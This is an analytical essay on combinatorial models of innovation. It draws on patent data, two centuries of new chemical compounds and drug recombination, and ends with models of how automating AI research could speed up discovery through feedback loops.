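The evidence for constant individual productivity is weaker than it looks. Bellina and colleagues count inventors as active only in years when they file a patent, so average output per active inventor can't fall below one patent, and a researcher who works all year without success isn't counted. Stable output per active inventor is therefore compatible with Jones's evidence that each unit of research effort yields less and less growth. The data also do not show that discoveries attract inventors, because a firm that hires more researchers for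 some other reason will add both new inventors and new combinations to the patent record.

### When old components drop out

Growth by combination would also accelerate less if old components went out of use. In Solé and colleagues' model, each invention combines k earlier ones, and an invention becomes less likely to be used as a component as newer ones accumulate. They compare two kinds of this ageing.

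With power-law ageing, the weight of an old invention is its age to the power −γ, where age means the number of inventions made since. Adding up the weights of all N inventions gives a usable stock of N^(1−γ)/(1 − γ). Inventors choose k components from this stock, so the rate of invention is proportional to N^((1−γ)k). Growth reaches infinity at a finite date if this exponent is above one, which happens when

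k > 1/(1 − γ)

Without ageing, γ is zero and growth blows up for any k above one. If γ is 0.5, growth is exponential with pairs and still blows up with triples.

With exponential ageing, the weight is e^(−γ × age), and the usable stock cannot exceed 1/γ. The table uses γ = 0.000002 for exponential ageing, a value from one of Solé and colleagues' examples, and γ = 0.5 for the power law.

| Inventions made so far | Usable stock, power-law ageing | Usable stock, exponential ageing |
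|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 141 | 4,975 |
| 100,000 | 632 | 91,000 |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 432,000 |
| 10 million | 6,325 | 500,000 |

When the number of inventions grows from one million to ten million, the rate of pairwise invention rises 100-fold without ageing and tenfold with power-law ageing. With exponential ageing, the rate rises by only a third and then stays constant, so growth starts out hyperbolic but ends up linear, whatever the value of k.

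Neither kind of ageing explains steady exponential growth very well. Power-law ageing produces it only if (1 − γ)k is exactly one, and nothing in the model keeps it there. Exponential ageing makes the growth rate fall towards zero. But with ageing, a combinatorial process need not explode, and an early hyperbolic curve is a poor guide to later growth.

Components in this model age as later inventions appear rather than as years pass, so ten times the effort makes every stage ten times as fast and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. Real components also age with time, as engineers retire and factories close. Faster research would therefore leave more components in use at any time, so ten times the effort could speed up invention more than tenfold.

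### Telling the explanations apart

Local search can slow growth, as can costly testing, thin tails, ageing and making one draw at a time. In local search, inventors mostly combine technologies that are already close to one another. If each technology can usefully join only its ten nearest neighbours, 1,000 technologies offer about 5,000 pairs instead of 499,500. The number of pairs then grows in proportion to the number of technologies, so growth is at most exponential.

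| Explanation | Prediction that sets it apart | Data that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly testing | Good combinations pile up untested, and innovation follows research spending | Spending, and how often old combinations later succeed |
| Thin tails | Each record is a smaller percentage improvement, so steady income growth needs more and more records | Sizes of improvements, and counts of breakthroughs |
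| Ageing | Inventors use mainly recent components, however many old ones exist | Ages of the components in new inventions |
| One draw at a time | Novelty depends on the number of attempts, not on the years or the number of possibilities | New types plotted against total innovations |
| Local search | Inventors leave good combinations of distant fields untried | How often inventions join distant fields |

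Patent data strongly support local search. The patent office groups its codes into 474 classes. If inventors picked two codes at random from classes of equal size, both would come from the same class about once in 474 times. Youn and colleagues find that about 44 percent of patents with several codes have all of them in a single class. Examiners probably inflate this share by giving closely related codes to one invention, but hardly enough to explain a 200-fold difference. The share was about half before 1930, fell to about 30 percent after the Second World War and has since returned to half.

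Taalbi mapped Swedish products by how often firms moved from one to another. Firms were more likely to innovate in fields close to their existing products, though the pattern was less regular when they entered a field for the first time. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, shipbuilders and paper makers had far fewer nearby fields to move into than steel or radio makers did.

The patent research that Jones cites rules out severe ageing, since most old technologies still go into new patents. *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible* notes that in the simple urn the earliest elements always attract most of the attention, but Youn and colleagues find hardly any such advantage for older codes. Something must offset the older codes' head start, and mild ageing is a plausible explanation.

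The share of patents with new combinations stayed at 60 percent through wars and depressions, even though the yearly number of patents changed a great deal. This supports measuring progress in attempts instead of years, but it does not explain how many attempts people make in a year. The cost of testing explains that number, as well as the backlog of untested combinations that Teng found in anti-allergy drugs. Taalbi's proportional growth also fits this explanation, but it is weak support without spending data.

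None of these counts tests the thin-tails explanation, because they count a minor improvement the same as the invention of the transistor. Jones's evidence of a rising flow of breakthroughs is more directly relevant. Thin tails could therefore explain income growth while costly testing explains the number of innovations.

The clearest test would be a sudden change in research effort that discoveries had not caused. Suppose the number of researchers doubled overnight. If the effort of testing ideas is what keeps growth steady, there would be about twice as many innovations. If thin tails are the reason, the best technology would improve by much less than twice as much. If search is local, the result would depend on whether the newcomers explored new fields or crowded into old ones. We can't tell these explanations apart from the long-run record, because the number of researchers and the number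 of discoveries have mostly risen together.

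## Checking against chemistry: two centuries of new compounds

Chemists have kept a better record of their search than most inventors. Every compound has a definite composition and structure, so chemists can usually agree on whether one is new, whereas engineers may disagree about a slightly altered pump. Journal reports date a compound's first appearance and usually name the compounds it was made from. A database of these reports therefore comes close to recording a technology tree. It also covers both world wars, which suddenly cut research effort for reasons unrelated to how many compounds were left to find.

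Forgetting is a minor problem in chemistry. As Restrepo (2022) notes in *Chemical space*, any chemist with the right equipment can remake a compound from its published description, so the number of known compounds cannot fall.

### A doubling every 16 years

In *Exploration of the chemical space and its three historical regimes*, Llanos, Leal and colleagues (2019) measured the growth in new compounds from 1800 to 2015 using Elsevier's Reaxys database. SciPod (2021) gives its size as over 21 million compounds and 43 million reactions. Not all of the data were usable, and in a set of preliminary slides, *News on the history of chemical reactions*, Restrepo, Llanos and colleagues (2018) count about 16.7 million single-step reactions with a full record.

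The yearly number of new compounds grew by 4.4 percent on average, which means that it doubled every 16 years (ln 2/ln 1.044). Restrepo gives the fitted curve for year t as

s(t) = 51.85 × e^(0.04324 × (t − 1800))

(He prints 10 in place of e, but only e reproduces his other results.) The curve gives 52 new compounds in 1800 and about 565,000 in 2015, roughly as many as in all the years up to 1941 combined. By 2022 the total would be about 18.5 million.

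Two earlier counts gave different rates. Schummer (1997), in *Scientometric studies on chemistry I*, counted by hand from the indexes of printed handbooks. Bartosz Grzybowski and his collaborators later used a database of organic (carbon-based) compounds.

| Compounds counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, from handbooks | 1800–1995 | 5.5% | 13 years |
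| Organic only | 1850–1900 | 8.3% | 8.3 years |
| Organic only | 1900–2004 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| All kinds, from single-step reactions in journals | 1800–2015 | 4.4% | 16 years |

Over 215 years, the difference between doubling every 13 years and every 16 years adds up to a factor of almost nine. Restrepo attributes the slowdown in the organic series to the omission of inorganic compounds, which still made up a large part of chemistry before 1900. Once they are included, the early burst disappears. Anyone who tracked only organic chemistry, the fastest-growing branch, would have wrongly concluded that chemistry as a whole was slowing down.

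Llanos and colleagues divide the two centuries into three regimes. Chemistry World's *Chemistry is well suited to quantitative studies of its history* lists them as proto-organic (before 1861), organic (1861 to 1980) and organometallic (from 1981). Output varied less from year to year in each regime than in the one before.

Growth in the number of chemists would by itself make the yearly output of new compounds steadier. If the output of 25 independent laboratories each varies by 50 percent from year to year, their total varies by about 10 percent, and with 2,500 laboratories it varies by about 1 percent. But this smoothing should be gradual, and the changes around 1860 and 1980 were abrupt. Around 1860 chemists adopted structural theory, which describes how the atoms in a molecule connect and so lets chemists plan what to make. Nobody knows what caused the change around 1980, though Restrepo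 suggests computers or better instruments.

Structural theory seems to have made the output of new compounds steadier without making it grow much faster. This is easier to explain if chemists lacked people to do the work than if they lacked good targets.

### Two sudden cuts in effort

According to Restrepo, the First World War set the yearly output of new compounds back by 37 years and the Second by 16. On the fitted curve, going back 37 years reduces output to about a fifth, and going back 16 years reduces it to half. The first war did more damage because so much of the world's chemical research and industry was in Germany. Output recovered after both wars, and SciPod reports record growth after the first.

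The recovery is more informative than the fall because output caught up with its old curve. If it had only resumed growing by 4.4 percent a year from its wartime low, it would have stayed decades behind. Chemists must therefore have been able to do much of the postponed work in parallel once the laboratories reopened. This fits Weitzman's model once testing has become the bottleneck, but it fits badly with any model in which the wait for earlier discoveries limits progress.

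The catch-up may have other causes. Some chemists probably made compounds during the wars and published them afterwards, which would exaggerate both the fall and the rebound. The wars also changed what chemists worked on. Reports of new arsenic compounds rose during the First World War, perhaps because of research on chemical weapons.

According to an estimate in the 2018 slides, chemists would have reported more than three times as many new compounds in 2015 if the wars had not happened. I find this hard to reconcile with a full recovery.

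 The estimate probably treats the fast catch-up years as ordinary peacetime growth, although they would not have happened without the wars.

### The same few starting materials

Many recombination models let any component join any other, but chemists are much more selective. Restrepo (2024), in *Spaces of mathematical chemistry*, describes what he and his colleagues call the fixed-substrate approach. A chemist usually combines two or three compounds, one familiar and well understood and the rest new.

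The familiar starting materials come from a very small toolkit of compounds, such as acetic anhydride, methyl iodide and formaldehyde. Acetic anhydride has been the most used since 1940. The most popular starting materials have each taken part in about 70,000 reactions, whereas chemists seldom use a typical new compound again.

This habit alone could keep growth from exploding, just as local search could. The 18.5 million compounds on the fitted curve form about 170 trillion pairs, but only about 1.85 billion if one member of each pair must come from a fixed toolkit of 100 compounds. But the toolkit doesn't explain why the rate is 4.4 percent rather than 40 percent, since each new compound would still have 100 possible partners.

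Chemists also reuse their methods. Restrepo cites work by Grzybowski's group showing that the number of reaction classes grew no faster than linearly between 1900 and 2016, and that few new classes became popular. The most popular class joins a carboxylic acid to an amine. Chemistry World reports that the group concluded that most synthetic chemistry reuses well-known methods.

Old methods can produce new compounds when chemists apply them to different elements. *The six stages of the convergence of the periodic system* describes how chemists after 1925 applied reactions they knew from carbon chemistry to silicon and germanium, producing families of compounds that resembled organic ones.

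### How many compounds are possible

Chemical space is the set of all possible compounds. Its size depends on which compounds are counted. The best-known large estimate, 10²⁰⁰, dates from the 1990s. It covers molecules lighter than 1,000 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom) that contain only a few common elements, such as carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. Perhaps one in 10²⁰ of these would be stable, which leaves 10¹⁸⁰. Restrepo treats 10²⁰⁰ as a realistic upper bound, although the source he quotes calls it a lower limit.

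Other figures are counts of molecules that a computer has listed or could list. *Generic Strategies for Chemical Space Exploration* (2013) describes GDB-17, a database of 166.4 billion hypothetical molecules with up to 17 atoms of carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur and the halogens. Make-on-demand libraries are more practical. They contain compounds that may not have been made yet but that a supplier expects to be able to make from chemicals in stock.

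These libraries are so large because each added building block multiplies the number of possible products. If a supplier stocks 10,000 acids and 10,000 amines, one reaction between them gives 100 million possible products. A second reaction that attaches one of 10,000 further building blocks brings the number to a trillion. According to BioSolveIT's *Breaching Seven Trillion Compounds* (2022), the eXplore library contains just over seven trillion compounds, which come from 49 reactions and each take one or two steps to make. The University of Hamburg's *KnowledgeSpace* uses 117 reactions and contains more than 10¹⁵ molecules.

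The last column below extends the fitted curve to the year when the total number of reported compounds would equal each figure.

| What the figure counts | Number | Year the curve reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical molecules in GDB-17 | 166 billion | 2233 |
| Compounds in eXplore | 7 trillion | 2320 |
| Molecules in KnowledgeSpace | 10¹⁵ | 2436 |
| Possibly stable molecules under 1,000 daltons | 10¹⁸⁰ | about 11,300 |
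| All molecules under 1,000 daltons | 10²⁰⁰ | about 12,300 |

The last two dates are absurd, since the visible universe has only about 10⁷⁷ atoms, but they show that chemists are nowhere near running out of compounds. Only much smaller spaces have begun to fill. Leal, Llanos and colleagues (2022), in *The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s*, found that chemists had realised 13 percent of the possible two-element combinations by 1825 and 23 percent by 1868.

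The share of unexplored compounds that would be useful is harder to estimate. Monterrubio-Chanca and von Rudorff (2025) point out in *Representative Random Sampling of Chemical Space* that the subsets of compounds chemists normally study are strongly biased, so known compounds are a poor guide to the rest.

### Listed, made and tested

Listing a compound takes almost no effort, making it takes laboratory work, and testing it takes more. BioSolveIT's *Chemical Spaces* advertises a synthesis success rate above 80 percent for xREAL, another library with trillions of compounds. This is a vendor's claim, and it covers only whether chemists obtained the compound, not whether the compound was useful.

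Far fewer compounds have a measured biological effect. ChEMBL, a public database of such measurements, had 36 releases between October 2009 and July 2025, and according to *The (r)evolution of chemical space and molecular modeling*, each added about 70,000 molecules on average. That is roughly 2.5 million molecules in total, or one for every 2.8 million compounds in eXplore.

Making every compound in eXplore would depend almost entirely on effort, because each is at most two reaction steps from starting materials that are in stock. At the fitted curve's 2022 rate of about 765,000 compounds a year, it would take about nine million years. A thousand times the effort would cut this to about 9,000 years.

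The speed-up looks much smaller if output keeps growing anyway. The curve reaches seven trillion compounds in 2320, 298 years after 2022. A sudden ten-fold increase in output, followed by the usual 4.4 percent growth, would bring that date forward by 53 years. A thousand-fold increase would bring it forward by 160 years, which cuts the wait by about half.

Robots can carry out syntheses faster, but Restrepo warns that the software directing them learns from past reactions and so tends to repeat chemists' old preferences. One remedy is to rerun known syntheses under different conditions and record the failures too. He calculates that doing this for a quarter of known compounds would take 4.6 million syntheses, which is about five years of the whole profession's output, or about six months with ten times the capacity.

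### Has the pace changed?

Nothing in the group's later work shows a change in the growth rate since 2015. Restrepo's 2022 and 2024 articles both rely on the original series, and his total for 2022 is an extrapolation.

Database totals can't fill the gap. In 2020 the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences' *Exploring the chemical space* referred to over 30 million substances, while *Elemental Stoichiometry as an Ecological Biosignature with Applications to Life Detection* (2026) reports over 250 million compounds in Reaxys. Growth of 4.4 percent a year would have turned 30 million into only about 39 million by 2026, so most of the difference must come from what each source counts.

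Sources disagree more about whether the new compounds are as original as they used to be. The 2018 slides report that new combinations of elements have appeared more slowly since 1980. CAS's *Innovation in small molecule discovery accelerating* argues the opposite for molecular frameworks, the rings and connecting chains that give a molecule its basic shape. CAS sells chemical data, so it has some interest in good news. But the two findings are compatible, because chemists can build new frameworks from the same four or five elements with the same reactions.

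### Drugs as sets of parts

Teng examined the chemical parts that make up anti-allergy drugs. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, consists of a carbon ring with two functional groups attached, an amide and a hydroxyl. Teng used an algorithm to identify 1,044 different functional groups in 13,786 drugs from 310 firms.

A drug is novel in this scheme if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. It is a recombination if all its groups are old but the firm has never put them together before, and a refinement if the firm has. The 79 percent of drugs that count as recombinations therefore include some that repeat another firm's combination. If a combination has to be new to the whole market, the share falls to 65 percent.

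Between 1990 and 2010, the novel share fell from 20 percent to 8 percent and the recombined share rose from 68 percent to 82 percent, while the number of new drugs stayed at around 650 a year. Part of the fall in novelty may be an artefact, because the database has few records from before 1985 and some old groups could look new in the early years.

A typical drug contains roughly five of the 1,044 groups, which can form about 10 trillion sets of five. A firm that knows twice as many groups can choose from about 32 times as many such sets, but Teng finds that it patents only about twice as many drugs over the next five years. Something other than the number of combinations limits what firms produce, and the obvious candidate is the cost of making and testing molecules.

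Teng also built a growth model and fitted it to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model drops by 80 percent in the short run and to zero in the long run. The long-run result depends heavily on the assumption that firms increasingly rediscover groups others already have, so truly new ones become ever rarer. With recombination, the old groups are enough to keep growth going. These results come from a working paper about one class of drugs, so the percentages can't safely be applied to chemistry as a whole.

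### How many chemists, how many steps

The number of chemists has also grown exponentially, according to several studies that Restrepo cites, and he leaves open whether this explains the growth in compounds. The answer depends on how fast the number of chemists grew. Suppose there were 100 active chemists in 1800. If their number grew by 4.4 percent a year, there were about 1.1 million in 2015, and the average chemist reported one new compound every two years at both dates, so the increase in chemists accounts for all the growth in compounds. If it grew by 3 percent a year, there were only about 57,000 in 2015, and each reported an average of ten compounds a year, 19 times as many as in 1800.

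A count of compounds also leaves out depth, the number of successive reactions needed to make each one. A thousand new compounds could all be one reaction away from chemicals in stock, or they could form a single chain in which each is the starting material for the next. If each reaction takes a day, enough chemists could make the first set in one day, but the chain would take almost three years however many chemists worked on it.

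Known organic chemistry is much closer to the first case. Restrepo describes a core of heavily used compounds and a periphery that chemists can reach from it in at most seven steps. So most of the growth since 1900 has probably added width rather than depth, which helps explain how chemists could catch up after the wars. The step count leaves out other delays, such as the time it takes to invent a new reaction or instrument. Acetic anhydride took about 30 years after its first synthesis to become one of the ten most used starting materials.

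Recorded reaction times are also a poor guide to the minimum step time. They tend to be simple fractions or multiples of a day, which suggests chemists often stop a reaction when it suits their schedule. If each step needs five hours but takes up a whole day, a seven-step synthesis takes a week instead of 35 hours. A laboratory could shorten that week by running through the night, but not by hiring more chemists to work on other compounds.

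## Adding automated researchers to the models

How much an automated researcher speeds up discovery depends on which part of the work it takes over. Suppose a laboratory can make 100,000 different compounds, 1 percent of them useful, and can run 1,000 tests a year. If it picks compounds at random, it finds ten useful ones a year on average. The table shows what happens when machines improve one thing tenfold.

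| What improves tenfold | Tests per year | Share that succeed | Useful compounds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Number of testers | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Cost of each test | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Choice of what to test | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Number of compounds to choose from | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

Choosing compounds better could raise output to at most 1,000 useful compounds a year, the number the laboratory would find if every test succeeded. A wider range of compounds doesn't help while the laboratory already has more than it can test, for the same reason that the number of seeds drops out of Weitzman's growth formula. But with ten times the testers, tests at a tenth of the cost and ten times the success rate, the laboratory would find useful compounds at a rate of 10,000 a year. It would use up all 1,000 useful compounds in about five weeks, and would then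 need new kinds of compounds more than anything else.

None of these improvements shortens an individual test. If a drug has to sit on a shelf for three months to show that it stays stable, a laboratory with a million machines still has to wait three months.

### Access and prediction

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017) built a growth model around the last two rows of the table. They distinguish tools that help researchers find existing knowledge from tools that predict which combinations will work. For example, BenchSci searches millions of papers for antibodies that suit an experiment, while Atomwise predicts which molecules could become drugs.

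The model represents the burden of knowledge by giving each researcher access to only A^φ of the world's A ideas, where φ is between zero and one. If φ is 0.5 and there are 10,000 ideas, a researcher can use 100 of them. If the total quadruples, the researcher can use 200, which is half the previous share.

The accessible ideas can form Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that 266 ideas are enough for about 10⁸⁰. Each researcher turns these possibilities into new ideas at the rate

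β · (Z^θ − 1)/θ

β is a general measure of productivity, and θ measures how well researchers cope with a growing number of combinations. When Z is large, doubling it multiplies discoveries by about 2^θ. As θ approaches zero, the formula becomes β ln Z, or 0.69 × β × A^φ, so discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of accessible ideas.

The table sets β to one and doubles the number of ideas a researcher can use.

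| θ | Discoveries with 100 ideas | Discoveries with 200 ideas | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 139 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 620 | 20,460 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 10,230 | 10.5 million | 1,025 |

Two researchers with 100 ideas each and no overlap have 200 ideas between them. Working together, they discover exactly as much as they would apart if θ is zero, but more than 16 times as much if θ is 0.05. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect better prediction to be most valuable when researchers can easily form large teams. A language model trained on the literature of many fields might have a similar effect without the team.

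For L researchers who partly duplicate one another's work, the model multiplies this output by L^λ. With θ at zero, the number of new ideas per year is

0.69 · β · L^λ · A^φ

This has the same form as Jones's equation for new components, so long-run growth is again λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of the number of researchers. But φ now measures access to knowledge, which AI might improve. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and λ is one, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year. A tenfold increase in β does not change the long-run growth rate, but with φ at 0.5 it eventually makes the stock of ideas 100 times as large as it would have been. Ten times as many researchers would have the same effect if λ is one.

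### Why the gains from prediction might fade

An improvement in θ could have a much larger effect, but Agrawal and colleagues assume the effect is temporary. In their model, θ falls towards zero as ideas accumulate, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of prediction. A breakthrough in AI therefore produces a burst of discoveries, after which growth returns to its old rate.

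They offer no measurements to support this assumption. They make it partly because the model breaks down otherwise, with growth eventually accelerating without limit if θ stays even slightly above zero. With φ at 0.5, θ at 0.01 and a constant number of researchers, the growth rate falls until there are about 53,000 ideas, then rises. With θ at 0.001, the turning point comes at 5.3 million ideas. Data from before the turning point would show only slowing growth, so the historical record can't rule out a small, constant θ.

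Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that θ approaches zero is also too weak, because growth can still explode if θ falls too slowly. Suppose θ is 0.1 when a researcher can use 100 ideas and halves each time that number quadruples. With 400 ideas, θ is 0.05, yet each researcher makes about 2,000 times as many discoveries. To prevent explosive growth, θ has to fall about as fast as the number of usable ideas rises.

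A more serious weakness is that testing a combination takes no time or effort, as in Jones's model. A researcher who makes ten million discoveries a year would have to check at least that many combinations, so the explosive version is as unrealistic as the last steps of the TAP equation.

Imperfect predictors still leave a lot of testing to do. For example, if 100 of 100,000 molecules are useful, a program might correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. Fewer than 2 percent of the 5,085 flagged molecules would be useful. That is about 18 times better than choosing at random, but the laboratory would still run more than 50 tests for each useful molecule it found.

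### How far apart to look

AI may also change which combinations researchers attempt. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that decide how different two ideas should be before trying to combine them. One of its examples of a distant combination is econophysics, which applies physics methods to financial markets. Distant combinations succeed less often than combinations of neighbouring ideas but add more knowledge when they do.

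In their simulation, the success rate at distance d is proportional to e^(−d/(1 + 2α)), where α is the share of research tasks that AI performs. A success multiplies the stock of knowledge by 1 + d^0.6. Automation reduces the disadvantage of distant ideas. At a distance of 1, the success rate is 37 percent of the rate for the closest ideas if people do all the work, and 72 percent if AI does. If automation had no other effect on the choice of distance, the best distance would rise from 0.14 without automation to 0.86 with full automation.

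But a successful firm profits only until a rival replaces its product. A distant combination gives rivals more to build on, and AI makes it cheaper for them to do so. Firms that expect to lose their market quickly have less reason to attempt distant combinations. In the baseline simulation, the distance firms choose peaks when AI performs about 80 percent of the tasks.

The decline after the peak is very small. Solving the equations with the published values gives a distance of 0.10 without automation, 0.193 at 80 percent automation and 0.191 at 100 percent. Knowledge grows faster as automation increases, all the way to 100 percent, because more frequent discoveries outweigh the slightly smaller gain from each one.

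Growth can slow if the gain from each discovery shrinks faster than the rate of discovery rises. One discovery a year that adds 10 percent to knowledge gives 10 percent growth, whereas two a year that add 4 percent each give only about 8 percent. Bazzichi and colleagues get this result with a second set of values, in which distant discoveries help rivals more and new firms crowd one another less. The chosen distance then peaks at about 25 percent automation, and knowledge growth peaks at about 70 percent automation. From there to full automation, the distance falls by more than half, but growth falls by only about 6 percent.

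These thresholds are illustrations, not forecasts. With the second set of values, the economy produces fewer than three innovations a century at any level of automation, unlike any real economy. The baseline also assumes that the price of AI rises in step with wages, so AI never becomes cheaper relative to human researchers. The model does show that competition between firms can make research less ambitious as it gets faster, even if the AI works perfectly.

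Evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows or broadens what scientists study. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, which found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5 percent. Scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive to begin with. Another study they cite found that AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, led researchers to study proteins whose structure was unknown. Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that AI could first make work within each field more uniform and later make fields easier to combine, because the fields would share more language. This prediction has not yet been tested.

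### Is testing keeping up?

AI companies use their own systems heavily, so they are a natural place to look for a gap between producing ideas and testing them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several measures. At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the amount of code each engineer adds to shared programs per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that their own productivity had increased about fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

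Slow testing is one possible explanation for the difference. If an engineer spends five days writing a program and five days reviewing and testing it, writing eight times as fast cuts the total from 10 days to 5.6, so the engineer finishes projects only 1.8 times as fast. However, the surveys cover different people, and AI may write longer programs for the same job. Self-reports are also unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues mention an experiment in early 2025 that found AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

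AI systems seem to advance fastest where testing is easy. They generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, where a score immediately shows whether a change has helped. They often fail at complex debugging, where it is harder to tell what has gone wrong. These benchmarks are simpler than real research, so they probably understate how much of its difficulty lies in testing.

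Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at choosing what to test. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of its researchers, the models' decisions were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Better choices would help in the same way as the higher success rate in the laboratory example. However, Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the better decisions may have been only slightly better.

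Drug research suggests that good judgement about predictions remains valuable. According to studies that Bazzichi and colleagues cite, AI speeds up discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and it most helps firms that know the field well enough to reject false positives. Firms without that knowledge have to test more of them to rule them out.

### When discoveries improve the researchers

The models so far treat automated researchers as an outside input. In AI research they are also the product, so a discovery can improve the researchers that make the next one. Discoveries in the gold-rush model of Bellina and colleagues attract more people to a field, whereas these discoveries let the same computers do more or better research.

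Cunningham and colleagues describe this loop in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable system. Greater efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort raises efficiency further. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

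- the return to research, or how much efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort
- the elasticity of research effort with respect to AI capability
- the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency

If the product is above one, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of people and computers. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In the table's example, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and, without feedback, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

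| Strength of the loop | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 192 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.56 | 16 months | 41 months | 56 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 10 months | 5 months | 4.7 years |

A feedback loop can greatly speed up progress even when its strength is below one. At a strength of 0.56, a thousandfold improvement arrives about 18 times sooner than it would without feedback, though progress still slows over time. At 1.3, improvement in the model becomes infinite within five and a half years.

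### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop's product is currently below one. They set the return to research at one, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate the third number at 6.5. The product therefore exceeds one if a one-point rise in the index increases research productivity by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.154).

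Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has since quadrupled, as Anthropic's staff reported, each additional point has raised it by about 9 percent, and the strength of the loop is about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold for the loop to reach the threshold.

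Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. If the gain was 1.4- to 2-fold, as in METR's survey, each point added only 2 to 4 percent. But an average over 16 points might not show a recent increase. If productivity rose from twice to four times its original level over the last four points, each of those points added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing.

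The return to research is also uncertain. Estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on the size of the systems and which stages of training they cover. If the tenfold estimate is right and research inputs only tripled, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent per point. A gain of 9 percent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the gains in METR's survey would not. If efficiency improved only 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. The evidence modestly favours the view that the loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration.

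Even a strong feedback loop can weaken as it runs. If two parts of the training process each use half the computing power, eliminating one part's use only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of training much faster than others, which could produce growth spurts that end when the slower-improving parts account for most of the computing power used.

Experiments could be one of the slower parts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data and the computing power needed for experiments among the things that could slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If automated researchers propose ten times as many experiments for the same computers to run, most will have to wait.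 Weitzman's testing bottleneck applies here too, with computer time as the limit instead of laboratory staff.

More researchers also can't always replace better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes a standard model for implying that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early language models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Increasing the amount of work per unit has no effect on tasks that AI can't do at all.

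### Loops that run through the rest of the economy

A loop within AI research could also be strong while the rest of the technology tree hardly speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader abilities useful elsewhere. The loop needs only the narrow ones. They think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software and mathematics and much slower progress in work whose results are harder to check.

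Feedback between fields could help the slower ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

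A network of sectors can grow explosively even if no sector would do so alone. Suppose doubling the quality of software multiplies the yearly amount of software improvement by 1.52. This is less than two, so the growth rate falls as quality rises. Now suppose doubling the quality of computer chips multiplies software improvement by another 1.41. Doubling both then multiplies it by 2.14, so the growth rate rises by 7 percent with each joint doubling. If better software helps chip research equally, growth in both sectors keeps accelerating.

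In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, whereas the simulation starts with software research fully automated, so the two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet when some of the tasks are physical experiments.

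### The time to go round the loop

Modellers usually judge whether such a loop explodes by comparing past growth in the quality of algorithms with past growth in research inputs. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions this method. Past research inputs grew over years, so later researchers could use earlier results. A million automated researchers who all start on the same day can't use one another's results until those results exist, so they may achieve less than the historical data imply.

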